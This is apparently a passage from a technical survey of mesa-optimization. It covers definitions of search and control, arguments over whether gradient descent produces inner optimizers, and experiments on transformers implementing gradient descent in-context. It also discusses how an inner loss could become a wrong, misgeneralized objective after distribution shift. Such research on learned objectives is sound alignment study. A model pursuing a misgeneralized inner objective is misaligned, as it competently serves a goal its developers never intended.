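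The 2019 definition covers selection but not control. Demski agrees that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps but notes that the definition also excludes much more capable things. A thermostat corrects the temperature without comparing options. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, and it does complex things in a complex environment with no apparent representation of a target. A guided missile might even have a simple model of where its target is and an explicit aim of hitting it, but if it steered by a formula, it would still have no goal in the mesa-optimizer sense.

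Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller, because every move counts and it cannot take any of them back, but it chooses each move by searching through possible continuations. Selection can also contain control, because a good search algorithm has to decide which candidate to examine next and cannot recover the computing time it uses on a poor one. Demski calls the distinction loose and tries several ways of making it exact, none of which fully works. For example, one could say that only the end result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. Evolution by natural selection doesn't fit this definition, because it is clearly a selection process, yet each step affects the organisms in it.

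A predictor can select among candidates by any criterion it can compute from its input, but not by whether its predictions are true. Demski notes that if evaluating candidates becomes infeasible, a search turns into pure control, since the system can only produce one candidate and try to make it good. An image classifier is in this position when it comes to correctness, because it cannot check candidate labels against the correct one.

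Control in the missile's sense requires a process to steer. A language model can steer the text it is writing, but a classifier has no such process outside itself. A network might also steer its own computation, such as by forming a rough estimate in an early layer and correcting it in later ones. A researcher who looked only for lists of candidates and scores would miss this kind of optimization.

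The distinction also suggests two ways to judge a predictor, either by how well it finds the candidate that scores best by its own criterion or by how often its predictions are right. Demski observes that people already take the second, outside view of a learning algorithm when they measure how well its result generalizes to new data. The two measures may rise together in training. After a distribution shift, a predictor could still select very well by its own criterion while its predictions got worse. This is how a wrong mesa-objective would appear in a network that never acts.

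### Failing without a search

Some researchers think the emphasis on search is a mistake, because a system can competently do the wrong thing without searching. The agent with a fixed routine for each type of situation came from an argument for this view. The argument's main example is a simulated lunar lander. Two flags mark the real landing pads, which are always painted red in training. The lander might learn three rules. If there is red ground to the left, it fires its left thruster at 45% and its right thruster at 50%. If the red is to the right, it does the reverse, and if the red is directly below, it fires both at 35%. If the pads are later painted blue and a crater red, the lander will steer skilfully into the crater, although it has never compared two plans.

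The lander identifies red ground correctly, so we can describe it equally well as being mistaken about where the pad is or as having a goal that nobody wanted. More knowledge about the world would not necessarily correct it. The same holds for a network that never acts. A classifier trained to label landing pads in photographs of the same training scenes might detect red patches accurately and label them all as pads. Whether we call this an error or the wrong objective makes no difference to what the classifier will do next.

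Defenders of the search-based account accept simple examples like these. One doubted that rules alone could produce capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, but was unsure. Another asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics would have worked as well. The lander's three rules would not get it around an obstacle it had never met. The proponent answered that the routines could be arbitrarily complicated and could themselves contain searches. Such routines would make the agent more capable, but by allowing them the proponent also concedes much of what the defenders wanted, since search would then supply the capability even if the wrong aim came from elsewhere.

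This dispute matters less for a classifier or a predictor than for an agent. A predictor can be useful, widely used and systematically wrong about some kinds of input even if it can't overcome obstacles. So evidence that a network does no internal search is not evidence that it will generalize safely. Finding a search would still matter, because researchers might be able to use its criterion to predict the failures.

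### Whether gradient descent favors search

The conditions would matter little if training rarely produced internal search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that training probably doesn't produce it. The post disputes the claim that training favors search because it is compact. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, and the shortest program is usually some kind of search. An extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, and it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

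Gradient descent works under different constraints. The post describes a hypothetical network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training favors the best approximate answer within those limits, and there is no benefit to leaving capacity unused. If scoring one candidate took a million operations, scoring 100 of them would use up a whole step that could instead perform one calculation a hundred times as large. Search is worthwhile only if it improves the answer more than other uses of the same computation, and a large bundle of heuristics might often be a better use.

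The post acknowledges that in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving random mazes, there may be no shortcut that beats searching. It also notes that evolution had to fit the instructions for a brain into a genome, a limit gradient descent doesn't have, so the human example may not carry over to networks. Finally, the argument concerns only the evaluation of candidates. Gradient descent might still produce networks that perform control, including ones that represent a desired state and act on the difference between it and the present state.

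A commenter cited the argument that more settings of the weights produce simple behaviors than complex ones. The post's author replied that training seems to favor functions that are small in a mathematical sense, which need not have short descriptions. They did not settle this disagreement about how neural networks generalize.

Much of the rest of the disagreement was about the word "search". The post's author meant a process that evaluates many candidates before returning the best. John Wentworth, who gave further arguments for expecting inner search, meant a general problem-solver, which takes a specification of a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. This is close to the separability condition, since such a process must accept different objectives. Wentworth pointed out that people working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies,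 and called this search. The post's author guessed that such people evaluate a few dozen possibilities at most, and called this "not very search-like". Someone could therefore believe both that a network will do general problem-solving and that it will rarely evaluate many candidates.

The definition also affects how to classify a network that takes a few gradient steps on an inner loss. The post's author said that an algorithm taking five such steps in a space of a billion parameters would not be very search-like, because the result would be mostly due to whatever set up the starting point and the error signal. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, however, counts gradient descent itself as an optimizer.

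Another argument for inner optimization does not depend on compact programs. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that if general AI arrived within two decades through essentially current techniques, there was about a 70% chance that it would be a mesa-optimizer. He reasoned that gradient descent is simple and inefficient, so a system capable of sophisticated learning would have to do that learning itself. Prediction seems to need some learning of this kind too, because a language model has to infer from a prompt what the writer is doing. But a network can adapt to its input in ways that don't involve comparing candidates.

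We cannot determine from these arguments which kind of computation a particular network learned. The table shows what researchers would have to find inside the network to satisfy each view, and what they might find that would not be enough.

| View | What researchers would need to find | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Internal search is enough | Candidates with scores, and an output that changes when the scores change | A stored quantity that happens to be high when the output is good |
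| The objective must be separable | A part that holds the criterion, and machinery that serves a new criterion when someone replaces that part | A fixed calculation that happens to reduce some loss |
| Objective and capabilities must split cleanly | One criterion that explains most of the network's outputs, including those for unfamiliar inputs | A search that the network uses only for some inputs or as one step in a larger calculation |
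| The objective must concern outcomes | Predictions of what each possible output would cause, and a choice that depends on them | Scores for how well each candidate fits the input |
| Control also counts as optimization | Feedback that keeps moving the computation or the output towards some state, even after a disturbance | A calculation that never corrects itself |
| Harmful generalization needs no search | Rules that depend on a feature, such as red paint, that went with the right answer only in training | Errors on new inputs that follow no pattern |

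## Whether sequence predictors optimize an inner loss

Small transformers trained on sequences of numbers provide the clearest evidence so far of optimization inside a predictor. The data are simple enough that researchers can work out which weights would make a network optimize, and then check whether training produces them. The candidate mesa-objective is an inner loss, which measures how badly a simple model fits the examples in the network's input. If the network arrives at its prediction by lowering this loss, its in-context learning is a form of optimization that starts over with each input and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

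### A gradient step made of attention

Transformers pass information between tokens through attention layers. An attention layer computes three vectors from each token, which researchers call its query, key and value. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query by the key of each token in its context, which gives a score, and adds up the values in proportion to the scores. In most language models, a function called softmax first turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the update to a token with query *q* is simply

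$$\sum_i v_i \,(k_i \cdot q)$$

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* gives weights with which this sum carries out a step of gradient descent. Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the network has to predict the number that goes with 3. One approach is to fit a line *y* = *wx* by lowering half the squared error, summed over the pairs:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w - 2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2w - 4)^2$$

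If *w* starts at 0, the slope of this loss is −(2·1 + 4·2) = −10. With a step size of 0.1, one step moves *w* to 1, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 3.

A linear attention layer can get the same answer without computing *w*. Each pair supplies its first number as the key and 0.1 times its second number as the value, and the query is 3. The sum is then

$$0.1 \times (2 \cdot 1 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 2 \cdot 3) = 3$$

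Further steps would move *w* to 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2, which fits both pairs exactly. A stack of attention layers can take the same steps by changing the targets instead of *w*. While the first layer computes its prediction for 3, it also subtracts from each target the part that *w* = 1 accounts for, so 2 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2. The second layer computes the same sum with these new targets and gets 0.1 × (1·1·3 + 2·2·3) = 1.5. Adding this to 3 gives 4.5, which is what a line with *w* = 1.5 predicts.

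To see whether training finds such weights, the researchers trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with its own random linear function and usually ten example pairs. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent and made almost the same predictions, even for inputs on a different scale from those in training. Averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones gave a layer that performed just as well. This is better evidence than the matching predictions, because averaging the weights of two unrelated algorithms would usually give a layer that performs badly.

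In the forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, the user Blaine praises this experiment but finds the result unsurprising. One gradient step on a linear model is a linear operation, so Blaine considers it "almost a given" that a linear attention layer can represent it. The operation is linear in the query, since doubling the query from 3 to 6 would double the prediction. But linear attention is not linear in its whole input, as Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*. The term 2·1·3 multiplies three numbers from the input, and the layer could have formed other products that would have been useless for regression.

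Blaine's other doubts are harder to answer. Two-layer networks matched a variant of gradient descent rather than the plain version. The variant also transforms the inputs at each step, with an extra parameter that the researchers tuned, and Blaine suspected that they had searched for an algorithm that fit. A commenter replied that the variant closely resembles how gradient descent behaves on linear regression anyway. Layers with softmax did not match exactly either. The researchers themselves expected their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

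A further limitation is that the networks were trained to do regression from examples, whereas a language model is trained, at least at first, only to predict the next token.

### Predicting the next observation

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence. They generated each sequence by starting with a random vector and repeatedly multiplying it by a matrix, adding a little noise each time. Every sequence had its own random matrix, so a network could not do well by memorizing one. The training resembles that of a language model, except that the tokens are vectors of numbers and the base objective is low squared error.

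In one dimension, the sequence 1, 2, 4 contains the same two pairs as before, because 2 follows 1 and 4 follows 2. A network could use these pairs to estimate the rule behind the sequence and then apply the rule to the latest observation. In general, if *s*ₜ is the observation at time *t* and the matrix Φ is the current estimate of the rule, the inner loss is

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

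Von Oswald and colleagues call this the mesa-objective. They use "mesa-optimizer" for the mechanism that lowers it, whereas Hubinger and colleagues use the term for the whole network.

The attention construction needs each token to contain both an input and its target, but here observations 1 and 2 arrive as separate tokens. If the hypothesis is right, an early layer should therefore pair each observation with the one before it, and the trained networks contained such a layer. From the first layer's output at step 50, a probe could recover observation 49 almost perfectly but did much worse on earlier ones. In a harder version of the task, the network received only part of the system's state at each step, so it needed several observations to work out what the system was doing. In this version, probes could also recover observations 46 to 48 with little error.

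The later layers are harder to interpret. A single linear attention layer, given tokens that were already paired, learned one gradient step almost exactly. With six such layers, training produced weights so regular that von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head (a unit within an attention layer) with 16 and lose almost nothing. This is strong evidence that the network runs some compact algorithm. But they found the compressed version hard to interpret as optimization, and it does not exactly match the algorithm they had constructed for several layers.

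A next-token predictor needs a new construction because it cannot use later tokens when it updates earlier ones. In the two-layer example, the pair (1, 2) would have to update its target using only itself, leaving 1.8 instead of 1. The second layer would then bring the prediction for 3 to 4.74 instead of 4.5, so the stack would no longer perform ordinary gradient descent. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes proofs that, under this restriction, the original construction performs a version of gradient descent that is not guaranteed to reach the best fit.

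The new construction, called preconditioning, rescales the query (the current input) before taking a single gradient step. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the squares of the inputs add up to 5. Dividing a query of 3 by 5 gives 0.6, and the attention sum without a step size is then 2·1·0.6 + 4·2·0.6 = 6, the exact answer. Attention layers cannot easily divide, but they can approach 0.6 by correcting an estimate repeatedly. For example, they can start at 0 and add 0.1 × (3 − 5 × the estimate) each time, which gives 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. When the inputs are vectors, the network has to approximate multiplication by the inverse of a matrix in the same way.

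If the network used each of these values in the attention sum, it would predict 3, 4.5 and 5.25. These are also the predictions after one, two and three ordinary gradient steps. We could not tell from the outputs alone whether the layers were improving an estimate of the rule or rescaling the query.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that probes on later layers were better at recovering both the next observation and the rescaled input. The first result is weak evidence of optimization. Discussing a similar method for language models in the comments under *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, Blaine argued that later layers of any network should contain more useful features, so prediction from them should be easier. Blaine thought a single probe that worked at every layer would be better evidence of one prediction improving step by step, but von Oswald and colleagues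 trained a separate probe for each layer. The second result is stronger evidence, because a network that used some other method would have less reason to compute the rescaled input.

The researchers also tested standard transformers with softmax attention. As the input grew longer, the prediction error of a 3-layer network fell in almost exactly the same way as that of three steps of the constructed algorithm, and a 7-layer network matched seven steps. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict as well as possible, not to imitate the networks, so the match is less likely to be a product of the fitting. But they compared only errors, and two good methods might make errors of similar size.

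In one experiment, the researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear attention layer trained to imitate it. When the vectors had enough dimensions, this made little difference to the loss except at the first layer, which does the pairing. So the later layers seem to work much like the linear attention in the constructions, despite their softmax.

This counts against an explanation based on induction heads, which are circuits that find the earlier token most similar to the current one and copy what came after it. Given the query 3, an induction head would find the earlier input 2 and copy its answer, 4. Even a weighted average of the earlier answers could not exceed 4, while the fitted line gives 6. An induction head also depends on the softmax to pick out the best match. But its first layer does the same pairing that gradient descent requires, and von Oswald and colleagues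 suggest that this layer may sometimes be the first part of an optimizer.

### When training arrives at a gradient step

The experiments show what training found in particular runs, but Zheng and colleagues proved a result for a simpler case, a single linear attention layer trained on sequences in which each vector is a fixed diagonal matrix times the previous one. They analyzed gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starting from weights with a convenient structure. If the numbers in the first vector are independent, with a mean of zero and finite moments (averages of their powers), training always converges to weights that implement one gradient step on the inner loss, starting from an estimate of zero.

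When every sequence starts with a vector of ones, training generally converges to something other than plain gradient descent. In simulations, the result looked like a preconditioned gradient step.

A network can also learn the gradient step and still predict badly. If the first vector comes from a normal distribution, the trained layer's predictions are on average only one fifth of the correct values, even after very long sequences. This happens because the layer uses one step size for all sequences. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the ideal step size is 0.2, but for (10, 20) and (20, 40) it is 0.002. Using 0.2 on the larger numbers would give *w* = 200 instead of 2. Overshooting on large numbers increases the error much more than undershooting on small ones, so training settles on a small step. If every sequence starts with a vector that has a single nonzero entry of the same size, one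 step size works for all of them and the predictions approach the correct values.

A network with more layers could take more steps, but training may also find methods that involve no steps. In one dimension, the best *w* is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squares, here 10/5. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a small transformer that performs this division directly. In one training run, the network did not seem to use the expected part to divide, so the paper suggests there may be several kinds of solver. A network that divides directly would reach the minimum of the inner loss without searching for it, like the program that divides the number of heads by 20 instead of trying different probabilities.

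Researchers have also tested whether trained transformers still behave like general algorithms when the inputs differ from those in training. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), which introduced the regression set-up, found that networks stayed close to least squares, the method that finds the exact minimum of the squared error, when the examples were noisy or came from only one region. Later tests were less favorable. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports near-zero errors on familiar polynomials, but after a shift in the inputs, the networks behaved quite unlike least squares, which remained exact. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) describes examples designed to make transformers give a chosen wrong answer. These examples often affected least squares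 differently.

A fixed step size could explain some failures of this kind. If the inputs and targets both became ten times larger, a step size of 0.1 would move *w* from 0 to 100. But this is unlikely to explain the results of *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), which tested 12-layer transformers on unfamiliar targets. Scaling the problem tenfold made their squared error 100 million times larger, whereas gradient descent's would grow only a hundredfold if the targets became ten times larger. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites similar failures, found by Hill and colleagues, which correlated with statistical properties of the training data and suggested memorization. These networks had learned regression directly, so the results do not refute the 2023 experiments, but they make it harder to assume that a transformer with low error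 on a regression task is running a general-purpose optimizer.

### From number sequences to language models

Language models work with text, so it is not obvious what inner loss they could lower. Blaine's example is a prompt that lists the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks for the capital of Germany. The model has already learned from its training data that the answer is Berlin. The examples mainly show that the prompt calls for a correct answer rather than another question or a complaint about geography. To solve this by gradient descent, the model would first have to turn the text into a mathematical problem, and Blaine wanted to know how.

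Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the constructions prove only that suitable weights exist, not that ordinary training on text produces them. The 2023 experiments narrowed this gap by using next-token prediction, but their sequences came from systems to which least squares is very well suited.

In 2022, Dai and colleagues claimed to have found gradient descent in GPT-like language models. They rewrote the attention formula so that the examples in a prompt appear to add an update to the layer's weights. They also found that putting examples in the prompt changed the models' activations in directions similar to those produced by fine-tuning (further training) on the same examples. Blaine pointed out that the rewriting applies to any linear attention layer, whatever it computes. A gradient step requires a loss,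 and Dai and colleagues did not identify one.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a control, a network with random weights, which cannot have learned to optimize. The paper used a measure of how similarly the prompt and fine-tuning changed the attention layers' outputs, where 1 means the same direction. The trained model scored 0.17 on a set of film reviews, and the untrained one scored 0.18. On another dataset, both scored 0.06. The original version of the measure could give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25.

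A second measure, based on which tokens the models attended to, was more favorable to the original claim. On one dataset the trained model scored 0.31 and the untrained model 0.05, although on some others the untrained model did as well or better. So the control removes much of the evidence, but not all of it.

Deutch and colleagues also noticed that fine-tuning passes information backwards through the layers, since the change to an early layer depends on every layer after it, while information in a prompt can only move forwards. They designed a form of gradient descent in which each layer learns from its own guess at the next token. This raised the average score on the first measure from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. They stress that their results concern the claim that a prompt works like fine-tuning the whole model. A network that fits a small model within its activations, as in the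 constructions, would not have to resemble fine-tuning.

Shen and colleagues made a similar comparison on the language model LLaMA-7B, using four text classification datasets. They gave it one to eight examples, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and compared its accuracy and its ten most likely next tokens under each method. The results were clearly different, and in most of their tests, putting a few examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model classified 42% of news articles correctly, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%.

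They also argue from the order of the examples. Reordering the examples can change a language model's answer considerably, but it makes no difference to ordinary gradient descent, which averages over all of them. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent. It is less decisive against the stacked attention layers described above, where each pair can only use the pairs before it, so order also matters unless all the pairs lie on one line through the origin. Shen and colleagues tried variants of fine-tuning that process examples one at a time, but these were still much less sensitive to order than the model was when given the examples in its prompt.

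Shen and colleagues also object that the 2022 construction would require more than 99.99% of the weights in some matrices to be zero, while LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. This is weaker evidence, because other weights can produce the same attention scores without so many zeros. They also looked for smaller models within LLaMA by fine-tuning just one matrix in one layer, but they could not try every possible part, so a language model could still contain a small optimizer that nobody has located.

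More recent results have not settled the matter. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared three language models with simple classifiers that used the same examples. The models agreed slightly more often with a classifier that copies the label of the most similar examples than with one trained by gradient descent. When the examples were less relevant, the models did much better than either classifier, probably because they could draw on what they had learned in training. With ten examples each, the models classified 90% to 93% of film reviews correctly, against 72% and 73% for the classifiers. The comparison involved only outputs and one very simple gradient-based classifier, so it is weak evidence about the mechanism.

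On the other side, Zhou and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models adapt more strongly to unexpected examples. According to *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026), their evidence came from the models' tendency to repeat a sentence structure after reading it. If a model adapts by correcting its errors, a structure that is unusual for a particular verb should cause a larger error and therefore a larger change. The models showed this pattern, which gradient descent would produce. But any sensible learner should change its predictions more after a surprise, whether or not it follows a gradient.

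*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends Dherin and colleagues' proof that a context has the same effect as a change in certain weights. In its experiments, removing the context from Gemma 3, a Google language model, and changing the weights to compensate left the output almost identical. No one has obtained nearly as close a match with fine-tuning. But the equivalence would hold for any effect the context had, even a harmful one, so it does not show that the weight change lowers a loss.

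In their May 2026 review *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues call it a "still-debated hypothesis" that each transformer layer carries out one step of gradient descent. They also note that most theories of in-context learning lack a proof that ordinary training would produce the weights those theories require.

### Choosing among known tasks

A language model could learn from examples by inferring which of its training tasks they come from. Suppose a network has learned two rules, "double the number" and "add one", and treats them as equally likely. The pair (1, 2) fits both, so for the input 3 it would average their answers, 6 and 4, and predict 5. The pair (2, 4) rules out adding one, so the prediction becomes 6. This is Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it as evidence arrives. The network gives the same answer that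 gradient descent would give at its minimum, without changing any weights.

The two methods can give different answers on a new task. For the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 10), fitting a line would give 15 for the input 3, but neither known rule could produce that. Experiments on regression suggest that the variety of tasks in training affects which behavior appears. *High-Dimensional Statistics* describes networks that can both recognize tasks from their training and learn new ones from the prompt. According to *On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning* (2025), researchers have also reported a threshold of task variety below which networks perform poorly on new tasks and above which they approach the best linear methods. A language model's training text contains a huge variety of tasks, but nobody has counted them in a way that would show whether the model is above such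 a threshold.

Bayesian inference and optimization can also describe the same computation. Von Oswald and colleagues note that minimizing their inner loss, with a suitable penalty on large values of Φ, finds the most probable rule given the sequence. The Bayesian description defines the best answer under some assumptions, and gradient descent is one way to find it. Near-Bayesian predictions are therefore equally compatible with an internal optimizer and with a network that weighs a few stored hypotheses.

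The second kind of network might still count as searching under the 2019 definition. Its candidates are the tasks it already knows, and it scores each one by how well it fits the examples. The case is weaker if the network averages the tasks' predictions instead of keeping the best-fitting task.

Work on the parts of real language models gives some support to the idea of task recognition. *When Context Sticks* reports Yin and Steinhardt's finding that, in larger models, learning from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads. These are parts of attention layers whose output represents the task that the examples illustrate. Induction heads mattered less, though they may help function-vector heads develop during training. A representation of the task is not an inner loss, and the finding does not show how the model gets from the examples to that representation. The model could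 compare candidate tasks or match a pattern in a single step.

### Whether the network represents the loss

It is reasonable to conclude that the layers of small predictors trained on simulated sequences lower an inner loss. Several kinds of evidence support this, and it has been proved for a single layer under stated conditions. It is less clear whether these networks explicitly represent the loss, as the 2019 definition requires.

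In the attention construction, the context supplies the data for the loss and the weights fix everything else. Replacing the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) with (1, 5) and (2, 10) changes the best value of *w* from 2 to 5. But no prompt can replace the squared error, so critics who require a separable objective regard the layer as a fixed calculation.

The layer also never computes the loss itself, but this alone should not disqualify it. A programmer can run gradient descent on a regression problem using only the formula for the gradient, without ever calculating the loss. The program does need the error on each example, because the gradient depends on it. In a stack of layers that worked like the two-layer example, the activations would contain these errors as the unexplained part of each target. An experimenter could change one of them and check whether the prediction moved as the altered loss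 would imply. Von Oswald and colleagues did not report such a test. A positive result would be more direct evidence that the network represents a criterion than another match between error curves.

The small predictors come closer to meeting the condition that one objective should explain the whole network, because almost everything they output follows from fitting past observations and applying the result to the latest one. A language model does far more than adapt to examples, so even if it were proven to contain an inner optimizer, that optimizer might explain only a little of its behavior.

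There is some evidence that a prompt can supply the criterion as well as the data. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) gave language models sample outputs with scores, and the models shifted towards outputs like those with high scores. They prove that attention can weight examples by score as a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm does, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. If a model responded to any scores in this way, its criterion would be much easier to replace than the squared error in the regression networks. But imitating the highest-scored examples would look much the same, and would not require the model to score any candidates of its own.

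In the 2023 experiments, the inner loss also has the same form as the base objective, squared error on the next observation. Training averages this error over the predictions in many sequences, while the inner loss covers only past pairs within the current sequence. The layer that pairs each observation with its predecessor sets the target for each observation, and so determines what the later layers minimize.

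## Whether an inner loss can be the wrong one after the data change

In the small predictors that von Oswald and colleagues studied, an early layer pairs each observation with the one before it, and later layers reduce the squared error on those pairs. If the inputs changed so that neighboring items no longer belonged together, the later layers might minimize this inner loss just as well and still predict badly. If an inner loss counts as a mesa-objective, this would be a misgeneralized mesa-objective in a network that never acts.

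To establish that the inner loss is wrong for the new data, researchers would have to show that the network still comes close to minimizing it on the new inputs, and that the base objective no longer rewards the predictions at that minimum. If the network misses the minimum, its optimization has failed, which is a failure of capability. One way to distinguish the two is to compare the network's predictions on the new inputs with those that exactly minimize the old inner loss and with the best possible predictions. If the inner loss is wrong, the network's predictions should match those that minimize it but differ from the best ones. If minimizing the old loss still gives the best predictions, a wrong loss cannot explain the errors.

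Researchers also have to identify the inner loss before they change the data. Otherwise they could always find some function that the network's answers happen to minimize, even if the network doesn't optimize anything. They also need to measure how far the network falls short of the minimum on familiar data, because an optimizer can fall well short even there, as Zheng and colleagues proved for a single attention layer with a fixed step size.

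### Labels paired with the next input

One experiment by von Oswald and colleagues comes close to this test. They gave regression problems to 7-layer transformers that had trained only on the simulated sequences, without further training. The prompt alternated random, unrelated input vectors with their labels and ended with an input whose label the network had to predict. Each label was its input multiplied by a matrix of the same kind that had generated the training sequences, but now this rule held only at every other step, from each input to its label.

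The networks' errors fell as the prompts included more examples, so the networks learned something about the rule. But the errors stayed higher than they should have been, and von Oswald and colleagues traced this to the pairing layer, which still joined every item to its neighbor. In a prompt with ten examples, this gives ten correct pairs of an input and its label, but also nine false pairs in which a label seems to predict the unrelated input after it. The error also rose briefly before it fell, a pattern that researchers call early ascent and have also seen in language models.

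As a control, the researchers fitted ordinary least squares to the same mixture of correct and incorrect pairs. The error of this fit followed a similar curve, including the early rise. Since the control contains no transformer, the mispaired data alone are enough to produce the pattern.

A one-dimensional illustration shows what the wrong pairs do. Suppose that every label is *y* = 2*x* and that the inputs are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If *x*′ is the input that follows a label, then with many examples the inner loss reaches its minimum at

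$$w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \cdot 2x] + \mathbb{E}[2x \cdot x']}{\mathbb{E}[x^2] + \mathbb{E}[(2x)^2]} = \frac{2 + 0}{1 + 4} = 0.4$$

The correct slope is 2. The wrong pairs add nothing to the numerator, because a label and the next input are unrelated, but they add 4 to the denominator, because each label is now also used as an input. More examples therefore bring the estimate closer to 0.4, not 2.

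The early rise comes from chance effects that have not yet averaged out. Suppose the first input is 0.5, with the label 1, and the next input is −1. The pairs are (0.5, 1) and (1, −1). The best slope for them is −0.4, which gives a prediction of 0.4 for the input −1, when the right answer is −2. Predicting 0, as one might with no examples, would have been closer.

In the actual experiment, the matrices did not change the length of a vector, so the labels were as large as the inputs. The same arithmetic gives an estimate of exactly half the correct matrix. A network that fully minimized the mispaired loss would predict half of every correct label, and its squared error would be a quarter of the error from always predicting zero. This prediction is more demanding than a similar error curve, and researchers could check it with a method that Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) used in *What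 learning algorithm is in-context learning?* They gave a network one set of examples followed by many test inputs, and fitted a linear function to its answers to recover the weights those answers implied.

A slope of 0.4 minimizes the inner loss, but neither the regression test nor the original base objective rewards it most. One could object that the experiment changed how it graded the networks as well as their data. In training, every item counted towards the loss, but in the regression test only the labels did. When every item counts, 0.4 is the best single slope, because a slope of 2 would predict the labels perfectly but the inputs that follow them terribly. The best predictor, though, would use a slope of 2 after each input and predict 0 after each label. Its squared errors on a label and the following input would add up to 1 on average, compared with 4.2 for a slope of 0.4.

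Von Oswald and colleagues then improved the networks' performance without changing their weights. They added a separator token after each label and trained only the numbers that represent this token, on the regression problems. The error dropped considerably. Adding a trained prefix at the start of the prompt reduced it further, mainly for the first few examples.

The one-dimensional example shows that breaking up the wrong pairs can explain only part of how a separator helps. If the separator is 0, each label predicts 0, and 0 predicts the next input. The accidental matches disappear, so there should be no early rise. But the labels still serve as inputs and add 4 to the denominator, so the slope stays at 0.4. Any other fixed value makes the denominator larger and the slope smaller. For the estimate to approach 2, the trained separator would have to change how the network pairs its tokens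 or how much weight it gives each pair. We can't tell from the drop in error how much of the improvement came from such a change.

Early ascent has a rival explanation. Lin and Lee, in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), describe a model that first retrieves a task it knows from training and only later learns the task in the prompt. If the inputs resemble those of the wrong known task, the first few examples make the predictions worse. In one of their simulations, the wrong task gained weight until there were 32 examples, after which the estimate moved towards the right task. This explanation cannot account for the least-squares control, which has no stored tasks to retrieve. The two explanations also make different predictions for long prompts, where a model that retrieved the wrong task recovers but mispairing leaves a permanent error.

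The same transformers also received two regression tasks in a row, each with its own matrix. The best loss for the second task would have ignored the earlier examples, but the inner loss weights old pairs as heavily as new ones. Even with correct pairing, equal numbers of examples with slopes of 2 and 4 would give an estimate of 3. The networks still improved on the second task, as one would expect from a fit that moves gradually from 2 towards 4.

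### A penalty for noise that has gone

An inner loss can also become wrong when the pairs are correct. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large slopes to the squared error:

$$L(w) = \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Suppose the prompt contains the single point (1, 1) and the penalty λ is 1. The loss is then (*w* − 1)² + *w*², which is lowest at *w* = 0.5. Shrinking the slope makes sense if the labels are noisy, because noise may account for part of it. Without noise, 0.5 is a bad estimate, because one exact point determines the slope, which is 1. The best λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true slopes, so a penalty of 1 suits training data in which the two are equal. A network that learned this penalty and then received noiseless data could minimize its inner loss perfectly and still give the wrong answer.

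Von Oswald and colleagues' theory allows for such a penalty. They also designed an attention layer that solves the least-squares problem in one go. Training sets the strength of the penalty in this layer, and the strength then stays the same for every prompt, however noisy the prompt is.

Akyürek and colleagues found evidence that noise in the training data affects how an ordinary transformer learns to fit examples. They trained transformers on regression problems with eight unknown weights and looked in particular at prompts with too few examples to determine the answer, where different methods give different answers. After training on noiseless data, the network's predictions were much closer to ordinary least squares than to ridge regression or a single step of gradient descent. With noisy training data, other methods matched better, and larger networks came close to the best predictor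 for the data they had trained on.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* reports a shift in the opposite direction from the example above. The researchers trained the network on noiseless problems with 20 unknown weights, then added noise with variance 1 to the labels. The weights also had variance 1, so a penalty of 1 would have been best. But the network's error mostly followed that of unpenalized least squares. In the single-point example, this would mean estimating 1 when the best estimate is 0.5.

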